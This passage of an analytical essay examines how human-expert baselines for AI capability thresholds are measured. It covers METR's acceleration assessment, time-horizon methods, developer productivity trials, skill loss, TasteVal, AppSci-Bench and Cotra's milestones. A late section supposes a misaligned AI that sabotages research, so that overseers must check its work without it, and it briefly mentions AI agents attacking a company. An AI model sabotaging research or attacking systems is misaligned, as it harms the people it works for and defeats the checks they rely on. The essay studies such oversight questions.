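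The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump when the Mythos models appeared. Including the company's unreleased models makes this much harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which equal gains in points aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. Doubling the points gained per year may therefore be more or less than a doubling of progress by any other measure.

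Employees' estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If we treat 12 as the labour acceleration, Greenblatt's formula gives progress of 4.3x, more than twice what METR measured. His square-root guess gives 2.0x, which is very close to METR's measurement.

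That match is weak evidence, because the employees were describing the newest model, while METR's figure covers a year in which they mostly had weaker ones. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why Anthropic had to specify what it wanted to see doubled. Its researchers said their productivity had more than doubled long before.

These findings surprised METR's own team, which hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. On Greenblatt's formula, that speed-up corresponds to making labour 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

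Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

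METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that they had, though it accepted that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic first warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then announced on 10 November, in a document for investors, that it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model didn't meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

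As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A threshold for the pace of progress is hard to apply to a single model, because a company needs several models and the time between them to measure a pace. By the time it has those data, the faster progress has already happened. If Anthropic had waited for six months of data at double speed, it would have made a year's worth of progress before it could confirm the change. Acting on a forecast avoids the delay but leaves outsiders even less to check.

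### OpenAI's promised revision

OpenAI may change its baselines, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. In a separate document on how it complies with new AI laws, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. By August, the framework looked out of date, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, but didn't mention the 2021 or 2024 baselines.

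OpenAI was still using its existing framework when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* in September that Astra was Critical. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. The threshold it crossed does not refer to human experts or a date. A model qualifies if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

This avoids the usual arguments about which experts to use and what tools they have. But what counts as "well-protected" can change. If defenders use AI to fix the flaws that a model like Astra can find, next year's well-protected systems will be harder to break into. A model with the same abilities as Astra might then fall short of the threshold. That would be reasonable if the threshold is meant to measure danger, but it would make the threshold a poor record of how capable AI has become.

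OpenAI's most recent proposal would go further towards a moving baseline. *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, 30 November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as people's capabilities grow. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, each new model raises the limit for the next one. If they don't, somebody will have to specify what people can do without AI.

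## Measuring experts who no longer work without AI

Researchers can measure what people can do without AI only if those people agree to work without it. METR has tried this more than once with programmers, because its best-known measure of AI progress depends on how long tasks take people. Getting programmers to agree has become much harder since 2024.

### How METR timed people

METR's measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it using 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, and the longest take many hours. For each AI, they fitted the equation

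p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the AI's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes people, h is the AI's time horizon, β describes how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. When t equals h, p is 50%.

The equation accounts for people only through t, the time they took on each task. If they had all taken twice as long on every task, every AI's horizon would have doubled without any change in the AIs.

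METR paid people, called baseliners, to attempt the longer tasks so that it could compare AIs' results with theirs. *Think Fast* (2026) counts 563 attempts by 140 baseliners on HCAST, the largest of METR's three sets of tasks. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AIs while METR recorded their screens and audio. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

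METR's instructions let baseliners use their own code editor, search the web, read sites like Stack Overflow and run linters, which flag likely mistakes in code. They couldn't use Wolfram Alpha, online services that require an account, or any AI tool, including GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. In general, baseliners could use their normal tools as long as the tools didn't solve the task for them.

METR's instructions say that Google doesn't count as an AI tool. That rule was reasonable for a search engine that only returned links, but Google now also gives AI-written answers, so the rule allows some of the AI help METR wanted to exclude.

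Some experts used AI even for this baseline. Kwa and colleagues had to discard some attempts because the baseliners had used forbidden AI tools. METR allowed AI tools in RE-Bench, a set of seven eight-hour machine learning research tasks, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores. The baseline therefore compares AIs with assisted experts on some of the longest tasks and with unaided experts on most of the others.

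### Failed attempts

Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues set a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times and left out the failures, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

Suppose four people attempt a task. One finishes in two hours and another in eight. The other two give up, though each would have finished in 16 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours, but it would have been eight if everyone had finished. An AI that can do this task gets credit for a four-hour task instead of an eight-hour one.

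There were good reasons to leave out failures. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise or seemed to lose interest, which has little to do with how hard the task is for an AI. The payment scheme also encouraged baseliners to guess or give up early, since they could earn more by moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues applied their method for AIs to the baseliners and found a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low.

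A compromise is to treat someone giving up after five hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR (2026) noted in January that this would increase its measured task lengths.

When nobody completed a task, METR often had to estimate how long it would take. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one task for which METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor says that they were honest but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Yet when the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks that had estimated times, the overall trend barely changed, perhaps because the AIs of the time failed most of those tasks.

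The method also makes tasks look longer than they would be for an expert who knows the code. People usually work on code they know, but baseliners are new to the code they are given. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real problems from METR's own software, and the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81 minutes.

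These errors matter less for measuring progress than for deciding whether an AI has reached expert level. If every recorded time is half what it should be, every AI's horizon is also halved, but the horizons still double at the same rate. This is true only if the errors stay the same from year to year. METR now needs longer tasks, because METR (2026) found that uncertainty in the human times tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models, which are near the limit of its existing tasks. If METR times new tasks with people who have spent two years working with AI, the errors may change.

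### Two trials with developers

METR also ran two trials in which programmers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. In the second, many programmers no longer wanted to do the part without AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models. When it wasn't, they could still use search engines and autocomplete that didn't rely on a language model.

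Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without it) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saves time. The developers predicted an S of −24%, and economists and machine learning experts predicted −39% and −38%. The measured value was +19%. A two-hour task therefore took about two hours and 23 minutes when developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

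METR started another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | First trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

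The results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both later intervals include zero. METR warns that its figures are unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

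Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine of them take two hours each with or without AI, and the last takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Others said AI changed the quality of their work or the kinds of tasks they attempted, so the time they saved didn't always match the value they gained.

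METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much larger. It thinks people's reluctance to work without AI came mainly from expecting more from AI, though cutting the pay by two-thirds probably contributed.

The selection that spoils this trial would also spoil an ordinary human-expert baseline. If the only programmers willing to work unaided are those who get little from AI, the baseline describes an unusual group. They might be the best programmers, who don't need the help, or people who are slow to learn new methods, and we can't tell which from their willingness to take part.

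### Are experts worse without AI than they used to be?

Experts who don't want to work without AI may still work as well without it as they used to. But if they have lost skill, measurements of unaided experts in 2026 will understate what unaided experts could do in 2024.

According to an unsourced claim that has circulated online, a task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. If this were true and METR timed all its tasks again, every AI's horizon would become 2.5 times as long. That is 1.3 doublings, or about nine months of apparent progress at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. At the 143-day doubling time they found for 2024 models, it is about six months.

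A forecaster could tolerate an error of that size, but it could easily change whether an AI crosses a capability threshold. An AI as good as an engineer with ten hours would fall short of the eight-hour engineer's level on work that has to take a full day, but it would appear to do more than a 2026 engineer could in the same time.

METR's trials can't show whether programmers have lost skill, because S depends on both the time with AI and the time without it. Tasks took the first trial's developers 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, but took the ten who came back only 0.82 times as long. If we ignore the changes in people and tasks, this could mean that developers needed 31% less time with AI than before while their unaided speed stayed the same, or that they took just as long with AI as before and 45% longer without it. The more likely explanation is that the tools got much better,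 but some loss of skill could also have contributed, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

The best-known measurement of experts losing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

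This is suggestive but far from conclusive. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The drop is also much smaller than the claim about engineers implies. If programmers' output fell by the same proportion, an eight-hour task would take them about ten hours, not 20.

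Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, provide better-controlled evidence, though on whether using AI hinders people from learning new skills rather than whether it erodes skills they already have. They randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. This suggests that the supply of unaided experts could shrink even if today's experts forget nothing, because their replacements may have learned less.

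METR could test programmers directly by giving some of its old tasks to new baseliners with similar experience, under the same rules, and comparing their times with the old ones. It would also need to measure how often the new baseliners give up, because an average of successful times leaves out people who abandon a hard task after an hour. If more people now give up on hard tasks, that average could even fall.

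### Ways to get an unaided baseline

The cheapest solution is to keep using the old measurements. The people METR timed in 2024 had the work habits of that year, which no new experiment can fully reproduce. But AIs now complete most of the tasks that METR has human times for, and the old measurements don't cover the longer tasks needed to test newer AIs. METR also says that about 15% of its tasks are public, and anything available online may end up in AIs' training data.

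METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay should bring back some of the people who refused at $50 an hour, but it becomes very expensive for long tasks. Timing four people on a 40-hour task at $150 an hour would cost $24,000, so 50 such tasks would cost $1.2 million. In a reply to the task contributor, a METR researcher said the organization spent over $150,000 on baselining for the original time-horizon paper. Higher pay can also only make programmers more willing to work without AI, not restore skills they have forgotten.

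METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones where AI helps most. Another option it lists is to assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have no reason to choose tasks strategically, but METR expects recruitment to be harder because some people would have to give up AI for the whole experiment.

Recruiting people who never adopted AI would avoid the problem of lost skill, but there are few of them left. In METR's first trial, which began in early 2025, 93% of the developers had used language models beforehand. Competitive programmers and students still do a lot of work without AI, but competition problems are shorter and tidier than professional software projects. Experts who have avoided AI for years may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as working in a field where AI isn't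 much use.

Giving experts time to practice may work better than searching for experts whose skills AI hasn't affected. Researchers could pay experts to work without AI for a few weeks before measuring their baseline times. If their times improve quickly and then level off, most of the difference was probably due to lack of practice. If they don't improve, either the skill hadn't declined or it takes longer to recover. This would make each baseline even more expensive, but it would help separate the skills people have lost from those they have just stopped using.

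### Sharing the AI but not the judgement

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure experimental research taste, by which they mean skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They gave people and models the same AI programmer and compared only how well they directed it, so experts did not have to write code without AI.

A Researcher, which can be a person or a model, makes those decisions. The Researcher describes an experiment, and a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. Opus 4.8 also checks that the Researcher leaves the programming to the Coder and that the Coder doesn't offer research advice. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

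Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip, spread over at most 120 hours. The experts could use the Coder freely, but they weren't allowed to use AI to help design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

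The main score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the experts. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, so it needed slightly more than they did. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

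The design largely avoids the self-comparison problem. The experts and the models delegate programming to the same Coder, so they differ in judgement, which the test is meant to measure. The human baseline is also harder to beat because it uses the best result from at least two experts, while each model's score is an average over several attempts.

Splitting the work could handicap people more than models. An expert used to reading her own code may notice problems there that never appear in a report. The experts asked about the Coder's progress a median of 28 times per attempt, compared with 4 among the model attempts that asked at all. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether splitting the work hurt Opus 4.8, and it scored about the same (0.80) when it did everything itself. That result doesn't show how well people would have done if they had written the code themselves.

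The tasks also leave out part of what good researchers do, because the problem is already chosen and a reliable score shows whether each experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts never tried this harder version, so the lower multiplier can't be fairly compared with their results. Jaffe and Sherburn also saw the strongest experts measure how much results vary by chance and ignore any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

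An attempt can last five days, and it would be hard to be sure that nobody asked a chatbot what a strange result meant. If researchers come to rely on AI for designing experiments as they now do for coding, the ban will face the same problems METR has: some researchers will refuse to work without AI, and those who agree may have lost some of their skill. Dividing the task works for now because many researchers still practise the part that *TasteVal* reserves for them.

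### Allowing AI throughout

*AppSci-Bench*, from November 2026, lets people use AI for the whole task. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, tested whether AIs can build other AI systems for businesses. The builder has to question a simulated customer about what is needed, build a system and submit it for testing on new cases. On each of the seven tasks, two people tried the same thing with Claude Code, a programming agent, running Opus 4.8. They had a soft limit of four hours. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 on its own:

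| Task | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales data | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |

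Across the seven tasks, people with Opus 4.8 averaged 0.58 and Opus 4.8 alone averaged 0.54. Without the invoice task, both averages are 0.51. We would expect scores this close when the same model does much of the work in both conditions. We can't conclude from them that Opus 4.8 is as good as a human expert, because nobody measured what these people could build without it.

The comparison is more useful for finding out what people add. People got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model. Asking better questions may explain some of the human advantage on invoices and compliance. But with only two people per task, the result depends heavily on who they were. The better of each pair beat the AI's average on six tasks, and the worse did so on only two.

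The two sides also didn't have quite the same tools. The people used Claude Code, while the AI worked in a framework built by Srivastava and colleagues, who found elsewhere in the study that the choice of framework can change a model's score considerably. Counting only successful attempts also favours the AI. The resulting errors could easily exceed the 0.04 gap.

*TasteVal* shows whether a model's research judgement can replace an expert's, at least on tidy problems, while *AppSci-Bench* shows whether a company should keep a person working alongside the model it already has. The *TasteVal* design is better for a threshold meant to track how capable AI is becoming, because its experts' judgement doesn't improve with every new model release.

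### Novices with only the internet

Baselines for novices avoid some of these difficulties. People with no laboratory experience have no laboratory skills to lose, and many would be willing to try the work without AI. The main difficulty is controlling what they can look up.

In a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models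 would help.

The internet-only group differs from the novice with 2021 tools in OpenAI's safety policy. By 2025 the web contained AI-written search results, articles and forum answers, which a novice could read without opening a chatbot. An organiser can block the obvious AI services but can't easily remove all AI-written text. If some of that text helps, the internet-only group will do better than novices could have in 2021, and the study will underestimate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

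The STREAM reporting standard calls for developers to report which resources their human participants could use. "Internet access" is no longer a sufficient answer. A useful answer would specify whether participants could see AI-written search results, which sites the organisers blocked and how they checked for cheating.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for more rigorous and transparent human baselines in general, and provide a checklist for reporting them. For experts, it would now help to report how much participants normally use AI, when they last did similar work without it, and how many people declined to take part, as well as which tools participants had on the day. These details affect how readers should interpret a baseline of 20 hours, for example, which could come from programmers who work unaided every week or from the only three out of 30 who agreed to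 try.

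## Comparing AI with the assisted experts of the future

Since so few experts still work without AI, it may seem simpler to ask when AI will outperform experts who use it. In a forecast, those would be the experts of 2028 or 2030, using whatever tools exist by then.

Greenblatt's definition of TEDAI rules out comparing AI with the assisted experts of the future, partly because of the self-comparison problem. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he also objects that comparing an AI with "substantially augmented" future humans could be misleading and make the threshold harder to reason about. He doesn't elaborate, but both complaints are well founded.

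### What a forecaster would have to predict

To forecast when AI will overtake experts with January 2023 tools, a forecaster mainly has to predict how quickly AI will improve. To forecast when it will overtake the assisted experts of the day, they also have to predict

- how good the experts' assistants will be,
- how well experts will use them,
- how many experts will adopt them, and how soon,
- how skilled experts will be after training and working with AI for years, and
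- which tasks will still need a person.

The last of these can matter as much as the quality of the assistants. If AI helps with a share s of an expert's working time and makes that part k times as fast, her work as a whole becomes u times as fast, where

u = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

| Speed-up on the tasks AI helps with | AI helps with 60% of her time | AI helps with 90% of her time |
|---|---|---|
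| 3x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 10x | 2.2x | 5.3x |

Two forecasters could agree that assistants will make experts ten times as fast at some tasks, but disagree about how much of an expert's time those tasks take. One might then expect experts to be 2.2 times as fast overall, and the other 5.3 times. If AI helps only with tasks that take up 60% of an expert's time, even an instant assistant can't make her more than 2.5 times as fast overall.

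The share is hard to predict because AI improves much faster at some things than others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt says that AIs' judgement in unclear cases is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He had expected AIs' time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks that need little new thinking as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. Partly because of this, he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

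Experts' jobs may change too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that people in AI research could spend more time verifying that experiments have been designed and run correctly. Somebody who is excellent at designing experiments might be mediocre at checking hundreds of them a week, so the top experts of the future may not be the people who are top experts now.

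We don't even know how much AI helps people now. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann) reports that the effect varies substantially with the type of task, its difficulty and the user's skill, and that earlier studies often conflict. If companies release new models faster than people can get used to them, real experts will never have fully adapted to the newest one.

### Three years of progress against two baselines

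An assisted baseline can mislead even if we predict it perfectly. Imagine a 100-point test on which an expert with January 2023 tools always scores 60. The AI improves by 20 points a year, and each year another expert takes the test using the newest AI:

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with January 2023 tools | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Expert with the newest AI | 72 | 82 | 91 |
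| AI's lead over the 2023 tools | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| What the newest AI adds to the expert | 12 | 22 | 31 |
| What the expert adds to the newest AI | 22 | 12 | 1 |

Comparing the AI with the expert using 2023 tools shows how capable it has become, and on this measure it overtakes her in year two. The AI's uplift is how much it improves the expert's performance, which matters to someone worried about what people could do with it. An employer can judge whether the expert is worth keeping by how much she improves on the AI working alone.

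These numbers aren't interchangeable. In year two the AI has overtaken the dated baseline, but an employer who dismissed the expert would lose 12 points. In year three the AI is 30 points ahead of the dated baseline but still hasn't reached the level of assisted experts. If safety measures were set to begin at that level, they would not have begun yet.

The fall from 22 points to 1 happened partly because the AI left fewer points for the expert to recover. In year one, the AI missed 50 points and she recovered 22 of them, or 44%. In year two, she recovered 12 out of 30, or 40%, so she was almost as good at fixing the AI's failures as before. She got much worse at it only in year three, when she recovered 1 point out of 10. A harder test might have shown her adding 20 points in year two, so a forecaster who extends the downward trend may be predicting when the test will become too easy, not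 when people will stop being useful.

Small measurement errors also matter more with the moving baseline. The AI gains 20 points a year on the dated expert, so misjudging the dated expert's score by two points changes the crossing date by about five weeks. The assisted expert's lead over the AI shrinks by about 10 points a year, so the same error in her score changes her crossing date by about ten weeks. If her lead levels off at one point instead of reaching zero, underestimating her score by two points would make us conclude that the AI has passed her when it hasn't.

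### Employers, attackers and defenders

Still, an employer in year two can't hire an expert who has only 2023 tools. Realistically, the employer must choose between the AI, which scores 70 points, and the assisted expert, who scores 82, and decide whether the extra 12 points are worth the expert's salary.

Knowing that an AI has passed a fixed human baseline helps little with that choice. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted, and sees this as a flaw in the benchmark. But even a perfect benchmark of this kind would compare the AI with a person, and the employer wants to know what the person adds to the AI.

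Software engineering researcher Monperrus (2026) thinks AI already outperforms people at most digital tasks, so he proposes reversing the usual comparison and asking at which tasks a person is still "AI-competitive", meaning at least as good as the best available AI. One of his examples is a person who skims a 40-page report and finds the key point in ten minutes, at less cost than an AI that reads every word.

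The question is useful, but he doesn't specify which tools the person can use. He also says that people's value lies in steering AI, and a person who steers an AI is an assisted expert. An experienced accountant might do worse than the AI when working alone but catch enough of its mistakes to be worth employing, so she counts as AI-competitive only if the comparison lets her use the AI.

Security is another reason to use a moving baseline. Chan and colleagues note that an AI that finds software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and that a key question is whether defenders can use it before harmful uses spread. Suppose a new AI can find 90 flaws in a hospital's software, and experts with 2023 tools would have found and fixed 60 of them. Attackers using the AI could then exploit the 30 flaws those experts would have left. If the hospital runs the same AI first and fixes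 25 of the 30, attackers are left with five.

But the hospital has to actually do this. If it takes three months to install the fixes and attackers get the AI on the first day, the attackers can exploit all 30 flaws for three months. The baseline should be the tools defenders really use and how quickly they use them. A baseline taken from the best security teams would underestimate the danger to everybody else.

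### When people might have to do without the AI

The strongest reason to avoid assisted baselines is that an assisted expert's score depends on her AI trying to help. Greenblatt's definition was meant for discussions of misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. If a company suspects its AI of sabotaging research, it can't count on that AI to help investigate.

On our 100-point test, the expert with the newest AI is 12 points ahead of that AI in year two. If she has to go back to her 2023 tools, she is 10 points behind it, or further if she is out of practice. So people might appear comfortably ahead of an AI but fall behind it when they have to work without it.

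A company could let the expert use an older AI that it trusts more. In year two, an expert with the year-one AI would score 72, just ahead of the newest AI's 70. In year three, an expert with the year-two AI would score 82, well behind the newest AI's 90. This comparison is a better guide to whether people could check the newest AI's work, although the older AI might have the same faults as the newest one.

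A moving baseline can also hide risk that accumulates over several models, as can safety policies that compare each model with the last. And it compares a single AI with a single expert, although a company with one AI can usually run thousands of copies of it but can't hire thousands of top experts.

The right baseline for a threshold therefore depends on whether people would still have the AI in the situation the threshold covers. Employers and most attackers would, but people trying to find out whether the AI is working against them might not.

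### Coders without AI and AI without coders

Some forecasters avoid describing an expert by using a removal test, which compares what an organisation would lose without its people to what it would lose without its AIs.

For example, the AI Futures Project worded its definition of an automated coder differently in December 2025 and April 2026. To compare the two versions, let P be the speed of an AI company's work with people but no AIs, M its speed with AIs ("machines") but no people, and B its speed with both.

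In the AI Futures Project's December version, an AI placed in the present day qualifies if the company would work at least as fast with that AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AIs. M must therefore at least equal P. The company can spend up to 5% of its computing power on running the AI.

In the AI Futures Project's April version, the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AIs for their work. If it cared only about speed, it would prefer the layoffs exactly when M is greater than P.

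So the two versions agree on the basic comparison. Neither compares M with B, a fact that the name "automated coder" obscures. If B is 100, P is 40 and M is 45, the AI passes, but a company that actually laid off its engineers would lose 55% of its speed.

They differ in other ways:

- **Money.** A company deciding whom to lay off also considers cost. If P is 45 and M is 40, but the engineers cost $300 million a year and the AIs $100 million, the company may prefer to keep the AIs. They would then pass in April's version but fail in December's.
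- **Risk.** It is much easier to start using AI again than to rehire an engineering department, so a cautious company might keep its engineers even when M is slightly higher than P. This could make April's version harder to pass.
- **The company.** December's version uses a company of the present day. April's uses whatever the company has become by then, and its engineers may have relied on AI for years.

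An AI could therefore pass either version first. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the two editions. The AI Futures Project gives four reasons for changes to its forecasts, including stronger models and a lower estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need. The new wording isn't one of them, so the Project presumably regards the two versions as the same milestone.

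### Cotra's three milestones

AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra applies removal tests to whole sectors of the economy. She defines three milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence: adequacy, parity and supremacy. They follow her earlier definition, under which AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed.

| Milestone | What it requires | Example |
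|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs make some progress without people (M > 0) | P = 40, M = 5 |
| Parity | Removing the AIs costs more than removing the people (M > P) | P = 40, M = 45 |
| Full automation of AI research | Removing the people costs less than 25% (M > 0.75B) | P = 10, M = 80 |
| Supremacy | Removing the people speeds things up (M > B) | P = 5, M = 104 |

Parity is the automated coder's condition applied to a whole sector. Supremacy compares AI with people who have AI, so its baseline changes as AI improves.

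Cotra illustrates adequacy with farming. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and by 100% without people, because no tractor runs a farm by itself. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. So we can't simply divide a company's output into a human share and an AI share, and a huge benefit from AI doesn't show that AI can do the work without people.

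**Adequacy** is hard to detect because a company would have to let AIs run its research alone for months or years. Cotra points out that no company would bother to do this when the AIs could barely make progress. She guesses that today's agents would get stuck within weeks, but she isn't sure.

The result might also depend on small amounts of human help. Greenblatt had AIs attempt two huge software projects, and thinks they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. He first spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse, and he had to remind the AI to keep going and to tidy its code. According to Redwood Research, he expects large returns from a person giving the AI tips for 15 minutes every so often, perhaps once a day, which would be about 3% of an eight-hour day. An AI that gets stuck without that help isn't adequate, even if it does nearly all the work when it has it.

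Parity requires estimates of both P and M, so it also depends on finding people who still work well without AI. Cotra describes her 25% rule as a somewhat higher bar than parity, but an AI could meet the rule first. If a company's research is limited mainly by computing power, losing either its people or its AIs won't slow it much. Removing the people might slow it by 24% and removing the AIs by 20%. This would count as full automation under her rule, even though the people still matter more.

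**Supremacy** is easier to measure, because the people and the AI both exist and nobody has to work without AI. But the AI looks better when people use it badly. The AI in the experiment with fake hotel reviews would have met the condition for supremacy, because it did better alone than people did with access to it.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, and thinks parity could follow a couple of years later. She then expects supremacy within another year, because AIs equivalent to millions of researchers would greatly speed up progress. If she is right, AI research will pass from parity to supremacy far faster than chess did, and the choice between a dated and a moving baseline will shift the date of crossing the threshold by about a year. AI capabilities may still change a lot in that year if progress is as fast as she expects.

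### Companies that have reorganised around AI

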